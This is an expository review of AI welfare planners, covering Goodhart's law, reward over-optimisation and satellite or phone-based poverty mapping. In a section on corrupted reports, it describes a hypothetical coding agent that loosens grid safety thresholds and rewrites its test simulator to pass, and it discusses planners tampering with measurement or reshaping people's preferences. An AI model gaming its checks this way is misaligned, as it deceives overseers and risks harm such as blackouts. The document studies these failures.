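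Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that such a planner is unlikely to be a primary tool for social decisions, and propose a weaker standard called safety. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) is safe if, with high probability, each action it takes leaves society able to reach at least a chosen level of welfare under the best possible policy. Any AI system can be made safe in this sense by restricting its actions. The planner estimates the highest long-run welfare still achievable after each action, subtracts a margin for error, and blocks the action if the result is below the chosen level. The AI system then chooses among the remaining actions.

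This method works with any world model, but a worse model means a larger margin and fewer permitted actions, until none are left. Even a small error can rule out every action. For example, if β is 0.9, utilities range from just above 0 to 1, and the planner must keep half of the maximum welfare within reach, no action is permitted once the divergence exceeds about 0.001. This corresponds to predicting 52% for an event whose true probability is 50%. A "safe" policy may also be a poor one, because it only has to keep a good future available, not move towards it.

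### Averaging over people, time and chance

The formula above computes welfare in each period and then adds up the periods. Another planner might first average each person's outcomes over time and then apply the welfare function to the averages. The order makes no difference for the utilitarian sum, but it does for functions that favour the worse off.

Suppose two people alternate between 10 and 0, so that one always has 10 while the other has nothing. Nash welfare, taken here as the geometric mean, is 0 in every period. But each person averages 5 over time, and the Nash welfare of those averages is 5. If both people have a steady 4 instead, Nash welfare is 4 either way. So a planner that calculates Nash welfare separately for each period prefers the steady 4s, while one that first averages over time prefers the alternation. Calculating it for each period seems right for food, since a feast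 next year does not help someone who is starving now. It seems too strict for income, which people can save.

The same problem arises with chance, as it did for the prioritarian in Harsanyi's coin toss. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) prefer to compute welfare for each complete run of events and then take the expectation. If a planner instead computed welfare from each person's expected outcome, a policy could count as fair even if every run was unfair.

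*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, computing welfare before taking the expectation when a single run matters, and taking each person's expectation first when a policy runs many times and people's gains accumulate. By this rule, a planner that allocates clinic appointments every day could take each person's expectation first, but one that sets a country's pension policy could not, because each generation retires only once.

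Computing welfare over a complete run makes the planner's task harder. In standard reinforcement learning, the best action depends only on the current state, but a fair planner often also needs a record of who has already done well. For example, an AI assistant that buys dessert for a household needs a record of whose favourite it bought last week. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable, even to a close approximation, because the task includes the known hard problem of dividing indivisible goods fairly. Their algorithm keeps a running total of each person's gains and picks the action with the highest estimated welfare once future gains are added. It beat simpler methods in two simulated environments.

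People may also disagree about how much the future matters. Berdoz and Wattenhofer give everyone the same discount factor, but *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they pay $1 million each to expand it, they will each earn $6 million a year from then on. Alice, whose discount factor is 2/3, would expand immediately, while Bob, whose discount factor is 1/3, never would.

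| When they expand | Alice's discounted total | Bob's discounted total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The utilitarian sum is highest if they wait exactly two years. But the hotel looks the same every year until they expand it, so a planner that sees only the current state can't follow this plan. The best it can do is expand with a fixed probability each year, and a probability of one quarter gives 13.7. A planner that counts the years can find the best plan efficiently.

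Kim and colleagues note that a small change in inequality aversion can also produce a very different best policy. They compute a short list of policies instead of fixing one value. For every value from the utilitarian sum to maximin, at least one policy on the list achieves a set fraction of the best possible score. For a public health programme with limited staff, three policies were enough to guarantee 60%. Officials could then compare how the three policies affected people of different ages and levels of education, and choose between them instead of arguing about a parameter.

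### When the measure leaves something out

These guarantees all concern the utilities that the assessors report. If those figures are wrong, a planner that meets every condition will maximise the wrong thing. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

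Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of it for measures that omit something. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective mentions only some of them. The proof needs these conditions:

- True utility rises with every attribute, and so does the use of some limited resource.
- A large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for people, typically because each attribute brings diminishing returns.
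- At least one omitted attribute can fall a very long way.

Under these conditions, maximising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, however low. This happens because the system can raise its score by taking the resource away from an omitted attribute as long as that attribute is still using some of it.

Suppose a city divides 10 units of resources between a, which it measures, and b, which it does not. True welfare is √a + √b, and the proxy is √a.

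| a | b | Proxy | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2.00 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy is a good guide at first, since raising a from 4 to 5 increases both the proxy and true welfare. After that, true welfare falls, slowly and then quickly. The last unit of a adds 0.16 to the proxy but lowers welfare by 0.84, more than half of the total loss from the peak. Someone who checked the planner's results at a = 8 would see a large gain in the proxy and only modest harm. Welfare stops at 3.16 here because b can't go below zero. Losses can be unlimited, as in the theorem, only if the omitted attribute can keep getting worse.

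Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but can include only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they choose, users and designers together end up worse off than at the start. The attributes in the model could also be the wellbeing of different people. For example, if a welfare function leaves out everyone without a phone, the planner has a reason to take resources from them whenever someone with a phone can use those resources.

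### Corrupted reports and changed people

A planner can also raise measured welfare by interfering with the measurement. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and rewrites the simulator so the code still passes. Its reward rises, but so does the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A welfare planner scored on surveys could do something similar by scheduling interviews for the week after a cash payment, or by making it harder for unhappy people to respond. Adding survey questions helps when the survey leaves out part of welfare, but it does little to prevent this kind of manipulation.

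In a third kind of failure, the reports are accurate but the planner has changed the people who give them. Suppose Ana rates her life with the park at 3. The city could raise that to 7 by building something she needs, or by persuading her to expect less. A planner whose reward is Ana's rating will do whichever is cheaper. The extreme case is wireheading, a word that comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. (AI researchers also use it for a system that takes control of its own reward signal, which is a case of corrupted measurement.)

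Whether this counts as a failure depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist who objects to a planner drugging everyone into contentment has to find fault with the pleasure itself or with its later effects. A preference theorist has to decide which preferences count. If only Ana's present preferences count, the planner gains nothing by changing them, but gets no credit for an education that would give her new interests. If her future preferences count, the planner has a reason to give her preferences that are easy to satisfy.

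Berdoz and Wattenhofer avoid the issue by assuming that preferences never change, which they acknowledge is open to challenge. They point to earlier work by David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia in which the state of the process is the set of everyone's preferences and each decision changes it. That is more realistic, but it doesn't settle which preferences the planner should serve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) simulate a simple recommender whose suggestions change what its user likes, and find that optimising the measured score can become harmful. Tests on a fixed dataset would miss this problem because recommendations can't change the preferences recorded in it.

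### How accurate a measure has to be

A measure may contain errors even if it omits nothing and nobody tampers with it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write measured value as true value plus an error, and study what happens when someone selects only the options with the highest measured value. Those options score highly partly because they are good and partly because their errors are large and positive. Which reason matters more depends on how common very large errors are.

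If both true values and errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), very large errors are rare and selection remains useful even when it is very strict. If errors have a thicker tail than true values, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors. Measured and true value can then be negatively correlated among the top options, in which case stricter selection makes the result worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with thick-tailed errors it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measured and true value. This limit is roughly the top half of options for ρ = 0.9 and the top 14% for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and ρ = 0.99, their formula puts the limit at about two options in a hundred billion.

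So a planner can't work out from a correlation alone, even a very high one, how strongly to optimise. Picking the best of 1,000 policies means selecting the top 0.1%, which is fine in one case and reckless in the other. The outcome also depends on how the errors relate to the true value, not only on the thickness of their tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines errors that depend on the true value, including a case where large errors go with low true values. In that case, optimisation drives the true value towards zero, and does so faster when the errors have a thinner tail. Something like this could happen with wellbeing if a model overestimates the wellbeing of the people who are worst off.

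There is also reason to expect a planner to find large errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation moves a system towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator relies on superficial signs of quality. The evaluator's good performance on past data therefore offers little protection. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a simple case in which training lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward had looked predictive.

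Marklund and colleagues go further and argue that a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to be catastrophic for any sufficiently capable agent. They compare two baselines. An agent that acts at random is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. An agent that expertly pursues an arbitrary goal is far worse, because it rearranges the world for the sake of something nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two. To stay above the threshold, a proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true objective:

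(1/p) × D

Here p is the highest probability that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and D grows with the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The formula divides by p because the designer fixes the proxy before learning which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one turns out to be achievable.

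How worrying the bound is depends on the numbers. Suppose true value has a maximum of 1, the threshold is 0.5, expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal would score about 0.001, and p is one in a billion. The bound is then about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a large dataset could hold. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger figures. In their example, specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. That seems too pessimistic for human welfare, because a future that is good for Ana usually stays good for her after small changes. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes with the same value, but argue that this helps little if similar outcomes are about equally achievable.

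### Experiments on over-optimisation

Researchers can't easily test a welfare planner on a country, but they can study the same problem in language models. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score highly on it. Measuring the harm from optimising too far would require a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

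The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. One method of optimisation was to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. For this method, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's, and a and b are constants for a given proxy. By this formula the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different curve. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing.

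Ordinary noise would not cause the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never decline. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train directly on people's choices, with a curve of the same form as the one for reinforcement learning.

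The most recent of these scaling laws asks how much more optimisation extra data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the original model. They derive this from a model in which the system picks from a list of random values using noisy comparisons, and then test it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fits the results very well. It implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, so a planner cannot count on surveys alone to make aggressive optimisation safe.

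Over-optimisation also occurs outside language models, though not always. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran 30,400 tests in small simulated worlds with randomly chosen true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. They explain this pattern geometrically by picturing the possible policies as points in a room, where true reward increases to the north and proxy reward to the north-east. Walking north-east at first increases both. At a wall, the only way to keep increasing the proxy is to slide along it, and if the wall runs slightly south of east, each further step reduces the true reward. The limits on which policies are possible can therefore make a small difference between the two rewards harmful.

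### Remedies and their limits

Karwowski and colleagues prove that a planner can avoid any fall in true reward by stopping early, if it knows the maximum angle between the true and proxy rewards. It stops once further changes to its policy raise the proxy too slowly relative to that angle. In their tests this prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed angle is too small. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate in advance the point where true reward starts to fall. This seems right where true welfare is never observed. A city that can afford occasional detailed interviews could at least notice when measured and actual welfare begin to diverge, provided it keeps the results out of the planner's reward.

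Conservative optimisation keeps the planner close to existing practice. Developers of language models commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the divergence from the original model. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like early stopping and gave no better gold score for a given divergence, though they caution that the result may depend on their settings. Marklund and colleagues provide some theoretical support for moderation. They prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will improve on the starting point, however little information the designer can supply, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. But the theorem can't be used to find the right amount, and a planner held close to current policy can't deliver the large improvements that might justify using one.

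A planner can also allow for uncertainty about the objective by considering every reward function within some distance of its proxy and picking the policy whose worst score across them is highest. Karwowski and colleagues show how to compute such a policy. A more common approach is to train several reward models and distrust options on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-optimisation, but it fails when all the models make the same mistake. For example, ten wellbeing predictors trained on the same survey will agree about people the survey never reached, and may all be wrong.

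Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a planner whose objective omits some attributes that affect welfare. If the planner keeps everything outside its objective unchanged, any rise in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But the designers must then protect attributes they failed to list, so researchers have tried penalising large changes to the world in general.

Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective. In the example with 10 units, an extra unit of a is worth more than an extra unit of b until a reaches 5. A city that used a as its measure up to that point and then stopped or switched would reach the peak of 4.47. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revision yields steady improvement if the planner changes the world slowly relative to how often people step in and does not waste resources. Without the second condition, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch the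 planner off immediately.

Revision also depends on people being free to change the objective and able to judge how things are going, and a welfare planner can affect both. If it has already lowered Ana's expectations, she will see nothing to correct at the next review.

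## Estimating poverty and inequality from satellite and phone data

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner relies on asking a random sample of people how they are doing. This is difficult in many low-income countries, where household surveys and censuses are expensive and often years apart. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to fill the gaps with satellite images and phone companies' records of calls and messages. These methods estimate living standards, which are only part of wellbeing. But this is one of the few areas where machine learning already produces figures for whole countries that could be used in a social welfare function.

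### From surveys to maps

These estimates start with a household survey. Interviewers ask whether a household has, for example, a television, a car or a flush toilet, and researchers combine the answers into one score. They usually do this with principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights the answers to capture as much of the variation between households as possible. The International Wealth Index, one such score, runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for one with all of them.

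Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud's *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) uses a typical setup. Its scores come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), whose interviewers visit 20 to 30 households in each sampled village or neighbourhood. The researchers average the scores within each place and pair the average with a satellite image of the surrounding square, 6.72 km on each side. They train a neural network to predict the average score from the image, and test it on surveyed places kept out of training. They can then run it on images of places no interviewer has visited.

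Researchers can use phone data to estimate the wealth of individual people. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) asked survey respondents for permission to match their answers to their phone records. The records describe calls, messages, top-ups and movements between phone towers, and software turns them into about 2,000 features. A model trained to predict wealth from these features then estimates it for subscribers who weren't interviewed.

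Joshua Blumenstock, Gabriel Cadamuro and Robert On published the founding study of the phone method in 2015, and Neal Jean and colleagues published the one for daytime satellite images in 2016. Jean's team had too few survey labels to train a large network from scratch, so they first trained it to predict how bright each place is at night, a rough sign of economic activity that is available worldwide. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, explains that the network learned to pick out roads and built-up areas from this training, and the team then used these features to predict wealth.

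### How accurate the predictions are

Most satellite studies report R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the overall average everywhere:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.75 on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. It lists eight earlier studies with scores from 0.56, for Jean's method, to 0.76, but the studies used different data, so their scores are hard to compare.

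Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, first trained a network on three million pairs of images without wealth labels. Each pair showed one place in two seasons, so that the network would learn to ignore seasonal changes, such as a green field turning dry. After further training on full census data, it predicted wealth with an R² of about 0.86 in Malawi and 0.73 in Mozambique. A single model for 34 African countries, trained on the sparser DHS data, reached an R² of 0.63. Mapping the continent took about three hours of computing.

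In countries left out of training, the squared correlation between predicted and true wealth stayed above 0.65, but the predicted levels were less reliable, which matters for a welfare function. If a map scores every village in a country 20 points too high, it still correlates perfectly with true wealth, and the government could safely use it to rank its own villages. But an international agency could not use it to judge whether a village in that country is poorer than one across the border.

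Change over time is also harder to predict than current levels. When trained on full censuses ten years apart, Zheng and colleagues' model explained 69% of the variation in wealth change in Malawi and 46% in Mozambique. When trained on a full recent census but only 5% of the earlier labels, it explained 31% and 29%.

General-purpose language models can rank places by wealth from satellite images with some accuracy, without special training. Sarmadi, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level*, gave ChatGPT pairs of images from 608 surveyed places and asked which looked wealthier. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.56 with the survey's, compared with 0.78 for a network trained for the task. They developed their prompt around GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the gap may well be smaller now.

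The phone results depend heavily on what the model has to predict. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values in the four countries that Aiken and colleagues studied: Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo.

| Predicted from phone records | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|
| Asset index | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Multidimensional poverty | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Consumption | 0.09 | 0.54 |
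| Mental health | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Food security | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Even a correlation of 0.59 means the predictions account for only about a third of the variation in assets. Accuracy differs between countries partly because the samples differ. The Afghan sample had 528 households from the rural part of a single province, which were probably fairly alike, while the Togo sample covered the whole country. More survey data improves the predictions, especially over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people. But the models predicted mental health poorly in all four countries, and that is the measure in the table closest to how people feel.

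### Assets, consumption and area averages

An asset index measures what a household has accumulated. Consumption is the value of what the household uses up in a given period. It better reflects the household's current standard of living, and most official poverty lines in poor countries use it. Neither measures wellbeing under any of the three philosophical theories, unless the objective list includes material goods. A family with a television and a tiled floor may still be ill, in debt or afraid of its neighbours.

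Who counts as poor can also depend on whether poverty is measured by assets or consumption. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) compared an asset index with official estimates of consumption poverty in Sri Lanka's 331 divisional secretariats (local administrative areas). The correlation between the two rankings was 0.65. Only 17 of the 25 poorest areas by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by the asset index, so a model that reproduced the index perfectly would still miss eight.

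An asset index also lacks the true zero that Nash welfare requires, because owning none of the listed assets is not the same as having no wellbeing. Algama and colleagues' index takes negative values, and they label an area poor if it scores below −3. Adding up asset scores assumes that one more point is worth the same to everyone, which surveys of assets such as televisions and flush toilets cannot establish.

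Satellite maps also average over everyone in an area. A village whose five households score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 appears on the map as 6. Zheng and colleagues calculate from their maps that about 80% of Africa's wealth inequality lies within countries and 20% between them. Their figure compares the averages of squares 6 km wide, so it leaves out inequality within each square.

### Why predictions understate inequality

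Now suppose a model gives a separate figure for each of those five households, but pulls each figure towards the average. The table shows the effect of this pull, which is called shrinkage.

| | Five households | Sum | Lowest | Product | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 30 | 2 | 3,840 | 0.27 |
| Predictions | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 30 | 4 | 6,720 | 0.13 |

The predicted sum is right, so a utilitarian planner would not notice the errors. But the predicted Gini coefficient is half the true one, the worst-off household looks twice as well off as it is, and the product is 75% too high, so an inequality-averse function overstates welfare. With γ = 1, the true distribution is as good as one in which every household has 5.2. The predictions put that level at 5.8, against an average of 6, and so miss more than three quarters of the welfare loss from inequality.

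The usual measures of accuracy would not give this away. The predictions rank the households perfectly, their correlation with the truth is 1, and their R² is 0.75, the same as for the best satellite maps. (Real maps have less shrinkage than this and more random error.)

Shrinkage also changes what a planner would do. Suppose a programme can give two points to either the poorest household or the richest. On the true figures, the poorest would go from 2 to 4 and the richest from 10 to 12, so the gain in the logarithm of wellbeing is 3.8 times as large for the poorest. The predictions would go from 4 to 5 for the poorest and from 8 to 9 for the richest, which makes the gain only 1.9 times as large. Shrinkage therefore halves the priority that the function was meant to give the poorest, although γ is unchanged.

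This happens because researchers train the models to minimise expected error. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud give the example of an image from a place that scores 80, where the model has seen one similar image with a score of 80 and thousands with scores around 70. The model learns to predict a score near 70 because that gives the smallest expected error. For very poor places, the same process makes the predictions too high.

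How much predictions shrink toward the mean depends on R². The best possible model would predict, for each place, the exact average wealth of all places that look alike in the images. The variance of its predictions would be R² times the true variance, and a one-point difference in true wealth would appear on average as a difference of R² points in the predictions. Pettersson and colleagues' models fit this fairly well, with an R² of 0.74 to 0.76 and a slope of 0.79. A model with a higher R² shrinks predictions less, but some shrinkage remains as long as the images leave out anything that affects wealth.

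### Correcting the shrinkage

Pettersson and colleagues want one team to make a wealth map that many others can use to measure the effects of different programmes, an idea they call "one map, many trials". Shrinkage is a problem for this because it makes every effect look too small. Their simplest remedy assumes that predictions relate to true values by a straight line:

Ŷ = kY + m + e

Here Y is the true value, Ŷ the prediction, k the shrinkage factor, m a constant and e random error. The researchers estimate k and m from surveyed places kept out of training, then correct each prediction to (Ŷ − m)/k. In the five-household example, k is 0.5 and m is 3, so the lowest prediction, 4, becomes (4 − 3)/0.5 = 2, the true value.

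Their second remedy, Tweedie's correction, lets the adjustment vary along the scale:

corrected value = (Ŷ + σ² s(Ŷ)) / k

Here σ² is the variance of the random error, and s is the slope of the log density of predictions. s is positive where slightly higher predictions are more common and negative where they are rarer. The table compares the methods in a simulation where the true effects were known. A slope of 1 in the table means estimated effects rise one for one with true effects.

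| Method | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Training with a penalty for bias in any fifth of the distribution | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Correction using fresh survey data for 10% of places | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Linear correction | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | 1.00 | 0.04 |

They then used DHS data from about 69,000 places in 30 African countries. For the average wealth of local regions, Tweedie's correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. They also compared places that had received Chinese or World Bank aid with places that had not, once using surveyed wealth and once using predicted wealth. Tweedie's correction reduced the average gap between the two results from 0.69 to 0.57. A method that uses fresh survey data left a gap of 0.73 with data for 10% of places, but it did better than Tweedie's when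 it had enough fresh data.

These gains are hard to explain from the published formula. Pettersson and colleagues set k to 1 in the tests to isolate the effect of the density term. But when s comes from a group's own predictions, that term averages to zero within the group, so it should leave the group's average unchanged. The linear correction is easier to trust because its effect on averages follows directly from the straight-line assumption, and it did nearly as well in the simulation.

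Neither correction solves the problem for a welfare function, which depends on the whole distribution and not only on averages. Dividing by k stretches the random errors along with the real differences. For the best possible model with an R² of 0.75, the standard deviation of the raw predictions is 13% too small, so they understate inequality. After the linear correction it is 15% too large, so the corrected predictions overstate inequality. These errors cancel in averages over many places, but not in a Gini coefficient or a product.

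An analyst can correct the predicted distribution by adding a random error of the right size to each raw prediction. *Predicting Poverty* (2025) finds that this kind of adjustment can make population poverty estimates from simple regression models much more reliable. But the adjusted predictions are unsuitable for deciding whom to help, because each household's score is now partly random. A government that wants to both measure inequality and choose recipients would need the raw predictions as well as the adjusted ones.

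### How uncertain each estimate is

R² measures accuracy relative to guessing the average, so an R² of 0.75 doesn't show how wrong an individual estimate could be. Pettersson and colleagues estimated this with a model that returns a value for every percentile. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles should contain the true value 90% of the time, but it did so 79.5% of the time. They fixed this with conformal prediction, which checks the ranges against labelled places not used to train the model and widens them all by the amount needed to reach 90%.

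The median range was then 28.7 points wide on the 100-point index. A range of that width centred on the average neighbourhood runs from 18.1 to 46.8 and includes about 40% of all the neighbourhoods in the data. Households at the bottom of it have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the top have televisions and refrigerators. Other models of similar accuracy must have similarly wide ranges, even if no one has calculated them.

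For a programme with a cut-off at a poverty line of 20 points, using only the single best estimate misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line and 13% of those above it. Pettersson and colleagues instead classify a neighbourhood only if its whole range lies on one side of the line, and they adjust the ranges separately for each kind of error. This kept both error rates at 5% and classified 69% of neighbourhoods, compared with 34% for standard conformal ranges.

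They extend this into a method for distributing aid, called SAFE. Neighbourhoods that are almost certainly above the line get nothing, those that are probably below it get money directly, and interviewers survey the rest. In simulations for 17 countries, the budget was 100 per neighbourhood, surveying one also cost 100, and the poorest quarter were eligible. Giving money to every neighbourhood would deliver 100 to each eligible one, while giving only to eligible neighbourhoods, with perfect knowledge of which they were, would deliver 400. SAFE delivered more than the other practical strategies on average, whatever share of eligible neighbourhoods (up to 30%) the planner was willing to miss.

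One of those strategies, surveying everyone, uses up the entire budget at these prices. If a survey cost 10 instead of 100, surveying everyone would deliver 360 to each eligible neighbourhood, and SAFE could improve on that only a little. So the case for satellite predictions is strongest where surveys are expensive compared with the aid itself.

The method also treats a neighbourhood just below the line like one far below it, which a prioritarian would reject. Pettersson and colleagues suggest replacing the cut-off with a measure that counts how poor a place is. Their percentiles would make this fairly easy, because a planner could apply a curved welfare function at every percentile and average the results, instead of applying it only to the best estimate. Suppose a neighbourhood is equally likely to be at 18.1 or 46.8. The best estimate is 32.5, but with a logarithmic welfare function the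 prospect is only as good as being at 29.1 for sure. If the percentiles are accurate, adding up figures like 29.1 instead of 32.5 removes the overestimate of welfare that shrinkage creates, at least for differences between neighbourhoods.

The 90% guarantee holds only if the places used for checking resemble the places where the planner applies the model. It is also an average over all of those places, so the model could fall far short of 90% for nomads or for people in one province and still meet it overall. The guarantee does not cover Pettersson and colleagues' maps of Africa for 2021, because the older survey data they used for checking do not represent the whole continent in that year.

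### Finding the poorest places

Algama and colleagues judge poverty maps by how well they would help a government choose which areas to help. They combined 2013 phone records from Sri Lanka with satellite data and trained several models to predict the asset index from the 2012 census. If the government could afford to help a quarter of the country's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions, choosing them with the best models would include 83% of the poorest quarter. Choosing the divisions with the dimmest lights at night would include 45%, and choosing at random would include 25%.

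The share of the poorest quarter that a model finds depends on how the researchers test it. When they assigned divisions to the training and test sets at random, one of the models found 87%, because many test divisions had close neighbours in the training set. Keeping whole areas together in one set or the other lowered this to 83%. When they left an entire province out of the training set, the model found 94% of the poorest quarter in Western Province, which includes the capital, but only 46% in Northern Province, which the civil war hit hard. A government would most want a model for places like Northern Province, where surveys are difficult.

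Performance also fell as the target became narrower. The best model found 55% of the 100 poorest divisions. Someone applying maximin, or a rule close to it, needs accurate data on the poorest, where the map is least accurate. The Sri Lankan results may also somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, since Algama and colleagues cannot rule out that the image-processing network had seen labels from the test areas.

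Much of what satellite models detect is the difference between urban and rural areas. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested this in ten countries. The rank correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries, but 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, phone-data models for the whole country were likewise 20% to 70% more accurate than models for only its urban or rural part.

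Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock also found that the satellite models overestimated wealth in rural areas and underestimated it in urban areas, as one would expect when predictions shrink towards the mean and towns are richer. They simulated a programme that used the models to select the poorest fifth of places. In eight countries, the rural share of selected places was 1 to 5 percentage points smaller than it would have been using survey data. In the Philippines and the United States, it was 2 to 3 points larger. Wealth is less closely tied to urban living in those two countries, and the model missed poor people in built-up areas.

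The obvious fix is to shift the urban and rural predictions so that each group has the right average. This often helped, but it could make things worse in the Philippines and the United States, where shrinkage was not the main problem. It also required reliable data on which places are urban. When the researchers also estimated that from satellite images, the fix did little in most countries.

### People and years missing from the labels

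National surveys rarely include refugees, so models trained on them have little data from places like refugee camps. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UN refugee agency, applied a model trained on 1.2 million households in 36 African countries to areas with displaced people in South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia. Without any changes, the model had almost no predictive power. Its predictions clustered around the average of its training data, and R² was near zero or negative.

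They then retrained part of the network on surveys of displaced people and their hosts. In areas held out for testing, R² rose to 0.62 in South Sudan, 0.44 in Zambia and 0.28 in Cameroon. It was higher for squares that included part of a camp (0.66) than for other squares (0.41), perhaps because the layout of a camp is easy to see from above. But each square is nearly 7 km wide and includes surrounding host communities, so the 0.66 doesn't show how well the model works for people inside the camps. The predictions were still too close to the middle, which makes the poorest areas look better off than they are.

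Phone models have a different limitation because they cover only people who have phones. Aiken and colleagues warn that a programme for the rural poor could systematically miss those who don't. Averaging over an area does not solve this. If the phone owners in a village are its wealthier residents, their records will make the whole village look wealthier than it is.

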